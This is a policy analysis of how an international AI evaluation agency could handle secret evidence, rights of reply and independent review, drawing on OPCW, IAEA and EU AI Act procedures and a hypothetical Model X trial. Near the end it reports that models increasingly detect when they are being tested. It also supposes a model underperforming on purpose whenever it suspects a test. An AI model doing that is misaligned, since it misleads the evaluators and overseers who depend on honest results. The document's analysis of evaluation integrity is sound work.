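Finally, a state may supply intelligence, such as an intercepted message in which engineers discuss an ability they have not declared. The state will want to hide how it got the message, above all from anyone who could stop it from intercepting more.

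| Reason | Parts of the finding it affects | Who should not see them | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to a misuser | Elicitation methods; specialists' reasons for linking the test to real tasks | Almost everyone, including most governments | Until the information is common knowledge or good defences exist |
| Test questions | Description of the task; scoring rules and records | Mainly the developer | Until the agency retires the test |
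| Trade secrets | Description of the model and of how staff modified it | Competitors and the public | Until the technique is public or out of date |
| Intelligence | Grounds for opening the case; evidence of concealment | Mainly the assessed party | As long as the source needs protection |

None of these reasons justifies withholding the threshold, the standard of proof, the number of people tested or the staff's confidence in the finding.

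### Redaction and later release

The OPCW publishes its reports on chemical attacks with some passages blacked out. In the public version of the Kafr Zeita report, the OPCW team removed names, including that of the colonel who commanded the forces responsible. Every member state can read the redacted paragraphs in an annex. The team left its reasoning in place, so an outsider can still follow the argument about the brass valve and the falling cylinder.

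The annex discloses only part of the file. Unless circumstances required otherwise, the team gave all material from outside sources the highest classification and restricted it to people who needed to know. Member states therefore still have to trust the team's account of most of what the witnesses said.

OPCW (2017) sets out a confidentiality policy with three levels, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", based on how much damage a leak would do. Rank alone does not entitle anyone to see confidential information. Very sensitive items, such as diagrams of a production process, can stay at the inspected plant, where inspectors consult them during the visit. An AI agency could likewise examine a model's weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

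A state that supplies information chooses its classification, and nobody can lower the level without that state's written consent. If the state sets no end date, the classification lasts indefinitely. The policy forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation. But if the secretariat's staff classified its own information because of what it revealed about a state, the Director-General also needs that state's consent to declassify it. If an AI agency copied this rule, an assessed state might be able to block publication of an adverse finding. Drafters could avoid the problem by making conclusions public from the start and requiring consent only for the underlying documents.

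Confidentiality also binds staff who disagree with a finding. OPCW (2020) reported on an inquiry that found sufficient indication that two former officials had failed to protect confidential information about the investigation at Douma, in Syria. Part of the case concerned an assessment by one of them. An agency has to punish leaks if it wants states to share secrets, so it needs to give inspectors another way to record dissent. Its published findings should summarize any serious dissent.

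The IAEA's Board controls when the public can read the secretariat's reports to it. They start out "for official use only", which means they go to all member states, the UN and some other intergovernmental bodies. Under a 1996 decision, they become public after two years unless the Board chooses a different period, according to *IAEA Archives and release of records of Board of Governors* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2016). The decision exempts records of closed sessions and the annual report on safeguards in all states.

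The Board can release a report quickly when it chooses to. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is dated 27 February, and the Board released it five days later. Anyone can now read the agency's estimate that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear sites. The report also describes the letters in which the agency asked to inspect the damaged sites and Iran explained why it refused.

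Routine release has been slower. According to the Australian statement, by March 2016 the IAEA had reviewed most Board records only up to 2000. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* adds that the IAEA had never disclosed its release policy. At the WTO, by contrast, a member's restricted document normally becomes public automatically once the relevant body has considered it or after 60 days (WTO 2002). An AI agency would do better to release documents automatically, because a backlog could not then keep them secret.

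### File access in the European Union

Later release is little use to a company that has to answer an accusation now. The European Union has written detailed rules for this situation. Its AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose AI models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. Article 8 governs access to the file, which is the material the Commission has gathered on the case:

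1. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has no access to the file before this.
2. If the company asks, it receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.
3. The company names a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. Once they are bound by the Commission's terms, they may read the documents on the file without redactions, either electronically or at the Commission's premises. They cannot be employees of the company, and they may not tell it what the documents contain.
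4. Within a week of getting access, these advisers may ask the Commission to let the company see a redacted version of a further document, or to admit more outside advisers. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the company could not otherwise defend itself properly.
5. If the Commission thinks the request is justified, it asks whoever supplied the document to consent. If the supplier refuses, the Commission decides.

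Under Article 9, the Commission may require a supplier to justify each claim of confidentiality, provide a redacted version and describe what it has removed. If the supplier doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it notifies the supplier, who has one week to object. The Commission can still order disclosure after an objection, but it must give reasons and wait at least another week.

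The Commission may withhold a document even from the outside advisers if disclosure would harm the supplier more than it would help the defence. It may provide redacted documents instead of full access to avoid disproportionate delay. The company has no right to the internal documents or confidential information of the Commission and its scientific panel, which could well include test questions. The procedure also does not help against an interim measure, because the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

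The outside advisers can find a statistical error or a badly chosen comparison group. They may find it harder to tell whether the testers set up the model properly, because they cannot discuss the secret parts of the file with the model's engineers. They also have little time, since the company's written reply may be due after 21 days.

### Objections to the draft rules

Industry groups wanted stronger protection for secrets. In response to the Commission's March 2026 draft, CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that the file could contain source code and that too many outsiders would see it. CCIA Europe represents computer and internet companies. BSA (2026), which speaks for software companies, also raised concerns about the scope of the Commission's access to models. The draft's wording appears in PPC Land's *EU draft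 reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), and a comparison with the final text shows mixed results:

| Objection | Final text |
|---|---|
| Outside advisers should see documents only if they need to know | They may still read the file without redactions, subject to the exceptions |
| One week is too short to object to disclosure | Still one week |
| The Commission's access to models is too broad | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but may still include source code and weights |
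| Turning off a company's logs during tests endangers security | The Commission may still require a company to "disable" logs, but the draft's "and remove" is gone |
| The Commission need only "take into account" whether its experts have security protocols | It must also assess them, and may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets |
| Companies cannot object to an expert | They may submit reasoned observations about the expert |

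The dispute over outside advisers is awkward for industry because a company can be on either side of it. A company wants few people to read the file when it has supplied documents, but wants its own advisers to read everything when it is the accused. The final text favours the accused, which seems right when the outcome may be a large fine.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) warned that a company that can log the Commission's tests can learn the questions and adapt its model. Uuk was writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. CCIA Europe replied, in effect, that logs are part of the cybersecurity the AI Act requires, and suggested controlled test environments instead. Whichever side is right, a company without logs cannot check later what the testers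 did, so the testers should keep a complete record of their own and show it to the company's outside experts.

Uuk also complained that the draft did not require the Commission to publish its evaluation findings, which was the opposite of industry's complaint. He asked for public summaries with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation doesn't require them. The public may therefore learn nothing about an evaluation even when the accused company's advisers can read a great deal about it.

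### Evidence from intelligence services

The EU procedure depends on the Commission's power to overrule a supplier who wants secrecy. An international agency usually cannot overrule a state that has given it intelligence, because the state could stop cooperating.

The IAEA faced this problem in the late 2000s, when it questioned Iran about the "alleged studies", documents from member states that appeared to describe work on nuclear weapons. Iran said they were forged. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* told the Board that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was "unfortunately not authorized" to give Iran copies.

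International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged* quotes a letter in which Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote that the United States had not handed over originals because it had only forgeries. That doesn't follow, since a government may withhold a genuine document to protect a spy. But Iran had no reason to accept papers it could not properly examine.

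In another statement to the Board, ElBaradei called on the supplying states to let the agency share the documents. He also told Iran to say which parts were correct, which were fabricated and which had a non-nuclear purpose, and to provide documents and people who could support its answer. Iran could have done much of this without the originals. If an agency alleges that a named engineer carried out a test at a named workshop, the state can let inspectors interview the engineer and visit the workshop.

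Proving that a document is forged can require the document itself, not just a summary. In 2003, the IAEA showed that some papers about uranium from Niger, which the American government had used to justify invading Iraq, were fabricated. Inter Press Service reported that the agency compared their "form, format, contents and signature" with other correspondence. A summary would have preserved only the contents. According to the same account, which is critical of the agency, Iran supplied evidence that handwritten notes on a letter from May 2003 were forged.

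A party can answer a detailed allegation without seeing all the evidence, but it cannot properly challenge the authenticity of a document it has never examined. At a minimum, the agency should tell the party what it is alleged to have done, when and where. In the Kadi judgments, the EU's highest court required something close to this for people on sanctions lists. The agency should also give less weight to a document that the party could not examine.

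If an intercepted message describes a model's dangerous ability, AI inspectors can ask for the model and test it. The message is then only a lead, and the finding can rest on test results that the developer's outside experts can check. Nuclear inspectors often lack this option because they can't rerun a past experiment, such as one from 2003. AI inspectors lack it too if the developer has hidden or deleted the model, or if the allegation is that the developer cheated in an earlier test.

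### Secret evidence in the Model X case

In the hypothetical Model X case, the agency could publish all eight paragraphs of the finding because they contain numbers and judgments but no dangerous instructions. Member states could receive a fuller version that outlines the engineers' methods. The OPCW gives its redacted paragraphs to every member, but those paragraphs withhold names, which are less dangerous than laboratory advice. The agency should therefore keep the most hazardous details in a reading room on its own premises, open only to a few named scientists.

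The developer wants the scoring records for the two near misses, but these would reveal the marking scheme for a task the agency hopes to reuse. Under a rule like the EU's, two outside biologists could read the records at the agency and argue that a participant had failed, without telling the developer how the scheme works. Before the trial, the agency could also publish a cryptographic hash of the scheme, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. When the agency retires the task and releases the scheme, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the original.

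Now suppose that a rival state gives the agency a memo, apparently from the developer, which reports that an untrained employee completed a dangerous procedure with Model X's help. The state forbids the agency to show it to the developer or its advisers. Suppose also that the staff had set the threshold for "substantial" help at 20 points, so that the trial gives a probability of only 29%. If the memo is genuine, the staff would raise this to 80%. If it is forged, they would stay at 29%. Write q for the probability that the memo is genuine. The overall probability of substantial help is

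0.80q + 0.29(1 − q),

which exceeds 50% when q is above about 41%.

If the staff put q at 50%, they get an overall probability of about 55% and would find against Model X. But the developer, which could best tell them whether the memo is genuine, has not seen it. The agency should publish both figures, 29% without the secret evidence and 55% with it, and should not impose a lasting restriction that depends on the memo alone. This rule carries a risk, because the memo may be true. The agency could reduce that risk with a short interim measure, and use the time to test Model X on a harmless version of the procedure or persuade the state to release the memo.

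## The right of reply for assessed states and developers

A right of reply lets the assessed party see a draft finding with its grounds, and answer before the finding becomes final. A developer can use it to point out mistakes that the staff would miss. A full exchange has six steps:

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency tells the party which model and which question it is examining | The party may discard records that would have helped it |
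| Disclosure | The party receives the draft and its grounds | The party has to guess what to answer |
| Written answer | The party sends corrections and evidence by a deadline | Mistakes that only the party can see remain in the finding |
| Staff response | The staff accept or reject each point and explain why | The staff can ignore a good answer |
| Revision | The staff correct the draft | The finding keeps mistakes that the staff have already admitted |
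| Publication | The agency publishes the answer with the finding | Readers see only one side |

### Comments on chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected state rights before the inspectors issue their report. Under its Verification Annex, the state's representatives may watch all the inspectors' work, keep duplicate samples and ask for copies of the data on their plant. They can then check the inspectors' conclusions against much of the same evidence.

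The general rules, which cover routine inspections, set this timetable for the report:

1. Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors meet the state's representatives and the people responsible for the site, and give the state their preliminary findings in writing. A representative countersigns to show that the state has taken note of them.
2. Within 10 days of the inspection, the inspectors write their final report, which goes to the state immediately.
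3. The state may immediately comment in writing, and the inspectors must attach its comments to the report.
4. The report and comments reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.
5. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General asks the state to clarify them. If they persist, or the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay.

A challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of a violation, follows a different timetable. The inspectors have 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more. Within 72 hours of returning to their office, they send a preliminary report to the Director-General, who passes it to both states and the Council. The inspected state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. It may propose changes, which the secretariat adopts "wherever possible"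 at its discretion. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection.

In a routine inspection, the state comments on a report that is already final, so a mistake can stay in the text with the correction attached. In a challenge inspection, the secretariat can correct the text, but the special rules do not repeat the duty to attach the state's comments. A state could argue that this duty still applies, because the general rules hold wherever the special ones do not differ. If the duty does not apply, other governments may never learn which changes the state asked for. An AI agency should correct its draft first and then attach any remaining objections.

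The Council also sees the preliminary challenge report before the inspected state can propose changes. That may be acceptable in an emergency, but it puts the state at a disadvantage. There is little experience to show how well the procedure would work. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory".

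### When a party does not answer

Syria's former government did not use its opportunities to reply to the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team. The team spent nine months on its first report, about the attacks at Ltamenah, and repeatedly asked Syria for access. According to OPCW's *IIT Coordinator’s Remarks on the First Report* (2020), the team listed these requests in an annex and drew no conclusion about the facts from Syria's failure to cooperate.

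The team also tested Syria's defence, although Syria had declined to support it. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* describes how the team wrote to ask for details of Syria's claim that rebels had faked videos and trained civilians to pretend to be ill, but received nothing to support it. One version of the claim was that rebels had collected fragments of sarin bombs from the army's testing range. The team found this implausible because the chemical munitions tested there had contained sulfur mustard.

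Testing the defences a silent party might have raised protects it against some mistakes, but only if the investigators think of the right defence. The testing did not persuade Syria. Eight days after the report was published, Syria's response, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Sabbagh* (Sabbagh, 2020), dismissed the report's conclusions as resting on "false and fabricated information".

The member states separately gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the questions about its earlier declaration. The Director-General wrote to explain what Syria had to do, but its foreign ministry did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association. When Syria missed the deadline, the states suspended its voting rights and barred it from holding office in the organization. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) judged that this had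 the opposite of the intended effect. The OPCW reported in January 2026 that Syria first cooperated with one of the team's investigations after the government fell, when the new authorities provided documents and access to the country.

Silence is evidence against a party only if a party with a good answer would have been more likely to speak. Take the invented Model X case, in which the staff put the probability of substantial help at 58%. Suppose that developers of dangerous models stay silent 60% of the time and developers of harmless ones 30%. If this developer says nothing, the probability rises to

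(0.58 × 0.60) / (0.58 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.30) ≈ 0.73.

If both kinds of developer stay silent equally often, it remains 58%. A new agency would have no record from which to estimate these rates. An innocent party may stay silent to protect trade secrets or on a lawyer's advice, and a government that rejects the agency's authority may refuse to answer whatever the facts are. The team was therefore right to infer nothing from Syria's silence.

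A refusal to hand over a particular record can be more informative. If the agency offers to keep a developer's logs of its own biology tests confidential, the developer would have little reason to withhold favourable ones. The agency could draw a limited inference from a refusal if it had asked for the record in writing and warned of the consequences. The inference should never be the only basis for a finding.

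The agency can also refuse to clear a party that does not cooperate. In a letter of 29 January 2026, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It did not accuse Iran of diverting the material. The effect of a similar letter about an AI model would depend on the treaty. If a developer needs clearance before release, it has a strong reason to cooperate. If the treaty restricts only models that the agency has found dangerous, a developer can gain by refusing access, so the treaty needs a separate penalty for refusal.

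### Iran's answer to the IAEA

Iran did answer the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025, and did so within three days. At its request, the agency circulated the answer to all member states. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) contains 41 numbered comments, followed by nine conclusions. Some dispute facts and others dispute the agency's right to raise a subject:

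| Iran's objection | Type | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Varamin produced sodium sulphate until 2004 and was not a uranium plant | Fact | Production records, samples, former workers |
| No intact container left Turquz-Abad in the period at issue | Fact | Satellite images; Iran's film of workers dismantling a container |
| Explosions at Marivan disposed of old munitions | Fact | Military records, traces at the site |
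| Sabotage explains the uranium particles | Fact | The evidence that Iran said it had found |
| The Board's resolution mentioned two sites, but the report covers four | Mandate | The wording of the resolution |
| The Board closed the file on Iran's past activities in 2015 | Mandate | The Board's later decisions |
| Enrichment to 60% is lawful, so the Director General may not call it a concern | Mandate | The agency's statute and the Board's request |
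| Iran has no duty to provide early designs of new nuclear plants | Mandate | Iran's safeguards agreement |

The factual objections vary in quality. Iran reasonably pointed out that a failure to find sodium sulphate at Varamin did not prove that nobody had made it there, and that one poor satellite image was weak evidence of where containers had gone. Its sabotage theory needed more support. Iran said it had shown traces of sabotage to a senior IAEA official on 28 May, but it said only that supporting documents "could be made available in due course".

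The mandate objection to the number of sites is weak. The IAEA report quotes the Board's request for an assessment of "past and present outstanding issues", which is broad enough to cover all four sites. The request also undermines the argument that the Board closed the file in 2015, because the Board can ask again about a file it has closed.

Iran's complaint about enrichment is harder to dismiss. *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report*, a blog post by a long-standing member of the agency's safeguards staff, accepted that Iran might have a point if the Director General had gone beyond verifying agreements. But it rejected Iran's claim that monitoring removes any cause for concern. It also noted that almost all states have accepted modified Code 3.1, the rule on submitting designs early. Their acceptance doesn't settle whether the rule binds Iran, which calls it voluntary.

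Iran also complained that several allegations were new to it: the neutron sources and uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian, the uranium cylinders at Varamin, and a match between particles from Turquz-Abad and a laboratory known as JHL. Albright and colleagues, who are critical of Iran, agree that the report revealed some assessments for the first time, though they may mean only that these were new to the public. Iran also contradicted a footnote in the report about what the agency had told it about the particles. A dated list of every question the agency put to the party, like the annex on Syria, would make such disputes easy to settle.

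The Board adopted a resolution on 12 June, nine days after the agency circulated Iran's answer. On the same day Iran's ambassador addressed the Board and referred to the answer (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*). Iran was therefore heard before the vote, but its answer came too late to change the report. Showing Iran the draft earlier could have prevented factual mistakes and the complaint of surprise, but it would probably not have changed Iran's view of the agency's mandate.

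### Replies by AI developers in the European Union

The European Union hears developers directly. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out how a model enters that category. A developer whose model meets the law's threshold for high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks. With the notification, it may present substantiated arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands.

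The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Article 52 does not give the developer a right to see a draft designation, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a general right to be heard before an individual decision that would harm them. After six months the developer may ask for a reassessment, but it must offer "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". This rule suits a developer that has changed its model, but it seems to exclude one that discovers a mistake in the original assessment, because the mistake did not arise after the decision. An AI agency should let a party reopen a finding as soon as the party can show such a mistake.

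The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the developers' arguments with the list.

The procedure for fines is more generous. A developer has at least 21 days to answer after it receives the European Commission's preliminary findings, which come with the access to the file described in the previous section. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but it can extend the deadline if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons. The Commission must acknowledge receipt and give reasons for its final decision, but the regulation does not oblige it to respond to each point.

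Three weeks is enough to find a scoring error but not to repeat a trial with 120 novices. A developer that needs new data should be able to submit a plan for collecting them, and the agency should then decide whether the result could change the finding.

The EU rules also cover complainants, who may want a stricter outcome. If a company that builds products on a model filed the complaint that led to the case, the Commission must let it give its views before closing the proceedings. An AI agency could likewise invite comments from other member states before it clears a model.

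### Who should speak for the developer

Companies usually have no standing before international bodies because the treaties that set them up create rights and duties between states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the people responsible for a plant attend the meeting at the end of the inspection, but only the state can attach written comments to the report.

National officials partly fill this gap. India's National Authority instructs the officers who escort inspectors to protect the plant's interests and confidential information, and to clear up any doubts. The UK energy department, DESNZ, tells companies that the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 puts the Convention into British law. A company's legal duties are therefore to its own government.

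Governments have practical reasons to prefer this arrangement. A company that spoke for itself might reveal something its government considers secret, or contradict the government's position. An international agency would also find it hard to punish a company for lying, whereas the home state can prosecute it. But as the first section explains, the state may bargain away a good objection or never learn the trade secret that supports it.

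| Who replies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The home state | One official answer, from a government that can punish false statements by the company | The state may lack technical knowledge or have other interests |
| The developer | The people who built the model can correct mistakes about it | The state cannot protect its secrets or argue about the treaty |
| Both | Each can answer on the matters it knows | The answers may conflict and take longer to resolve |

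Hearing both the state and the developer is the best choice if they work to the same deadline, with the developer responding about the test and the state about the agency's powers. The state should have a few days to mark national secrets in the developer's response before anyone publishes it. If the two disagree about a fact, the agency should record both versions and check which is right. The right to reply directly matters most to a developer whose government is not a party to the treaty, because the developer may have nobody else to speak for it.

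Other companies may also need a chance to correct passages about them. In March 2026, about ten weeks after publishing the Kafr Zeita report, the OPCW added a note to a table of markings on the gas cylinder, explaining that such cylinders have multiple uses and that the markings were not meant to indicate this cylinder's origin or contents. Someone with an interest in those markings might have suggested the note before publication. In an AI case, the agency could show the developer of a comparison model the paragraphs about that model.

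### Delay, evasion and bargaining

One objection to a right of reply is that it takes time. If people can keep using the model while its developer prepares an answer, a 21-day delay allows 21 more days of possible harm. If the agency has imposed an interim measure, the delay hurts the developer instead, which gives it a reason to answer quickly. As with published reasons, the agency can restrict the model first and hear the reply before making the restriction permanent.

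Disclosure might also help a guilty party hide evidence. A developer that learns of an investigation could delete logs, retrain the model to fail the test, or copy the weights to another country. The chemical weapons rules reduce a similar risk. A state may learn the location of a challenge inspection only 12 hours before the inspectors land, and the inspectors monitor the exits once they reach the site. The state sees and comments on the draft report only after the inspectors have collected their evidence. An AI agency could secure the model and its logs before it explains what it suspects. This would not stop a developer from copying the weights, so the agency may sometimes have to restrict access to them before it gives notice.

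Bargaining is a harder problem. A powerful state could threaten to withdraw its cooperation unless the staff soften a draft, and staff who want access next year may agree. The instruction to adopt a state's changes "wherever possible" makes this easier by pressing the secretariat to accept them. An agency could require evidence for every proposed change, and publish the changes it made with its reasons. It could also forbid the staff to discuss penalties while revising the facts. These rules would not prevent private pressure, but they would make a concession harder to hide. The attached comments also help, because the staff can record a disagreement without weakening their own conclusion.

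### The reply in the Model X case

In the invented Model X case, the developer's outside experts read the scoring records and the materials the agency's engineers prepared. They wrote paragraphs 2 and 3 of the reply themselves, because they are not allowed to tell the developer what the documents contain. The agency then approved the wording for publication.

> We comment only on the facts of the trial. Our government will address the meaning of "substantial". We examined the two borderline successes with Model X. In one, the participant skipped a step that the scoring rules require, so that attempt should count as a failure. The agency's engineers also gave the novices who used Model X a checklist for planning laboratory work. The checklist would help anyone, with or without an AI model, but the comparison group did not receive it. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of Model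 X and the checklist. We ask the agency to correct the score and to repeat the trial with the checklist available to both groups. We will provide the same version of Model X.

This is a better reply than a general complaint about bias, because the staff can check each claim. Their answer is also invented:

> We accept the correction to the score. The result is now 27 successes with Model X and 17 without it. The difference falls from 18 points to 17, and our probability of substantial help falls from 58% to 55%. We also accept that only one group had the checklist, and our draft should have disclosed this. We do not think the checklist explains the result, because it contains no biology and only nine novices used it. A new trial would take about two months, so we will first ask outside scientists whether the checklist could have changed the result. We maintain the finding at 55% and will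 publish this exchange with it.

The corrected score leaves the finding just above the 50% standard of proof, so a small effect from the checklist could reverse it. If the checklist alone produced two of the 27 successes, the model's contribution would fall to about 13 points and the probability of substantial help to about 46%. This is quite possible, since nine novices used the checklist. The agency's engineers wrote the checklist, so the staff are judging whether their own colleagues spoiled the trial. The developer stands to lose months of revenue if the finding is upheld.

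## Independent scientific review of the evidence

In an independent scientific review of the invented Model X case, the question of the checklist would go to qualified people who did not produce the finding and have no stake in it.

Reviewers can do three jobs. They can repeat the measurement by running the trial again with new novices. They can check the analysis by rescoring the recordings and recalculating the interval from data the agency already has. Or they can judge the inference by asking whether success at a harmless task is good evidence of success at a dangerous one.

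Each kind of review misses mistakes that another would catch. A second trial that copied the checklist error would give the same wrong answer, only with data from more novices. A statistician could recalculate every figure correctly without noticing that the biologists had picked a task that doesn't resemble anything dangerous. The kinds of review also take different amounts of time, about two months for a new trial and perhaps an afternoon for a recalculation. An agency that promises "review" should therefore say which kind it means.

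### How laboratories check a sample

The OPCW has a well-developed system for repeating a measurement. It sends samples to "designated laboratories". To earn and keep that status, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs outside accreditation, must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and must have passed its last three with three A grades, or two As and a B. A test consists of six samples and lasts 15 days, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. A laboratory may miss only one planted chemical in three consecutive tests, according to a presentation published by AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency.

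In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of which it had temporarily suspended. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples. The OPCW publishes the grades, including the C or D that laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania received in 2024 or 2025.

During an inspection, OPCW chemists divide each sample into eight portions. According to a poster from the OPCW laboratory, one goes to the inspected state, two are for tests on site, and five are for outside laboratories in case the Director-General wants further analysis. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the final report must describe their equipment and methods.

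Most of these laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, including those of China, Iran, Russia and the United States, so they are hardly independent of governments. The OPCW relies instead on proven skill and on having several laboratories analyse the same material. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says the organization does not disclose which laboratories worked on each case. This makes it harder for governments to pressure a laboratory, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the chosen laboratories came from countries with an interest in the result. For Kafr Zeita, the OPCW team consulted four designated laboratories as well as its outside specialists, none of whom had worked on the incident before.

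The IAEA runs a similar network to analyze the cotton swipes that its inspectors wipe over surfaces in nuclear plants. IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes how the agency removes the names of the country and place from each sample before sending it out, and mixes in control samples that the laboratories cannot recognize. A laboratory that wanted to protect an ally would therefore not know which result to falsify.

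The nuclear network is short of capacity. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that it has 25 laboratories in twelve states and the European Commission. The number of environmental samples doubled in a decade to about 600 a year, and the agency's own laboratory can handle at most a fifth of them. Processing a sample takes a month longer than in 2019, and a new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify. Universities do very little of this work. Microscopy Australia describes its facility at the University of Western Australia as the only university-based laboratory in the world qualified to analyse these samples.

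Laboratories can say that a swipe sample contains enriched uranium, but the IAEA relies on its own staff to decide what that implies about the state. Committees within the agency review the evaluation of each state, and every year the head of the safeguards department appoints teams from the department to re-examine some of these evaluations (IAEA 2025 safeguards report). These reviewers have the security clearance and the expertise, but they work for the department whose conclusions they are checking.

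### Splitting a model

An agency can copy a model's weights any number of times and use a hash to confirm that the copies are identical, so in that respect a model is easier to share than a chemical sample. But the tests can still differ even when the weights are identical.

| What a fair repetition needs | Chemical sample | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tests the same thing | Inspectors divide one sample | The agency can copy the weights, but must also fix the instructions, tools and safeguards |
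| The object stays the same | A sealed portion changes little | The developer may replace the model during the tests |
| The testers are good enough | Proficiency tests exclude weak laboratories | A weak team may miss an ability that a better one would elicit |
| The testers do not know whose it is | The IAEA removes the country's name | The model's answers may give its developer away |
| The object cannot react | Chemicals cannot recognize a test | Some models can |
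| The assessed party can repeat the test | The state keeps a portion | The developer has the model but not the secret questions |

Tests of Chinese models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, show how much results depend on the set-up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI ran it on its own servers, in the compressed version that the company appears to offer to users, and first reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its set-up. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from the developer that only asks for an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so a laboratory unaware of it would have underestimated the model.

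Testers' access to a model also affects what they can measure. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, CAISI needed versions with some of their safeguards switched off. The way its developer hosted Kimi K3, another Chinese model, limited the tests that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could run for their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's overall score for hacking ability therefore rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The joint study gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on this benchmark, whereas CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%. Chance or a small change in the set-up could explain the gap.

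Models may also detect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If such a model performed below its ability whenever it detected a likely test, every laboratory could get the same misleading result.

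An AI agency could adapt the chemists' proficiency tests to deal with differences in skill between evaluation teams. It could train some models to have a dangerous-looking but harmless ability that appears only after the right instructions or some further training, and leave other models without it. Teams would receive both kinds unlabelled. The agency would grade the teams on missed abilities and false alarms, and give real cases only to those that passed. The check would be imperfect because a team that is good at finding planted abilities may be worse at finding natural ones.

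### Shared errors

Suppose that n laboratories each estimate how much a model helps novices, and that the agency averages their results. Each estimate has a typical error σ (its standard deviation). Any two errors have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the laboratories make unrelated mistakes and 1 if they all make the same one. The average contains n individual errors and n(n − 1) pairings between them, so its variance is

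(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

and its typical error is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each laboratory's estimate has a standard error of 9 points (σ) and the errors of any two laboratories have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ), averaging the estimates of three laboratories reduces the error to about 7.3 points, and averaging ten reduces it to about 6.7. Adding more laboratories cannot reduce it below 9√0.5, or about 6.4 points, because averaging does not remove errors that the laboratories share. Two laboratories with uncorrelated errors would be enough to reach 6.4 points.

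These figures are illustrative. The standard error of 8.7 points in the Model X trial measures only chance variation, which would average out over new trials with new novices. Giving the checklist only to the novices with Model X creates a bias that repeating the trial that way would not remove. If the agency sent its materials to three laboratories and all of them did the same, their results might agree closely, and readers would mistake the agreement for confirmation.

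Chemists face the same problem. Their main instrument separates a mixture and records the masses of its components, which they compare with the OPCW's database. The OPCW laboratory warns that the database may not contain the chemical a site is making. Two laboratories that relied on it could miss the same substance.

A second method is often worth more than another laboratory because it tends to fail for different reasons. Suppose that a cruder method has a typical error of 12 points, unrelated to the errors of the first. If the agency gives each result a weight of 1/σ², the combined error is

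1/√(1/9² + 1/12²) = 7.2 points.

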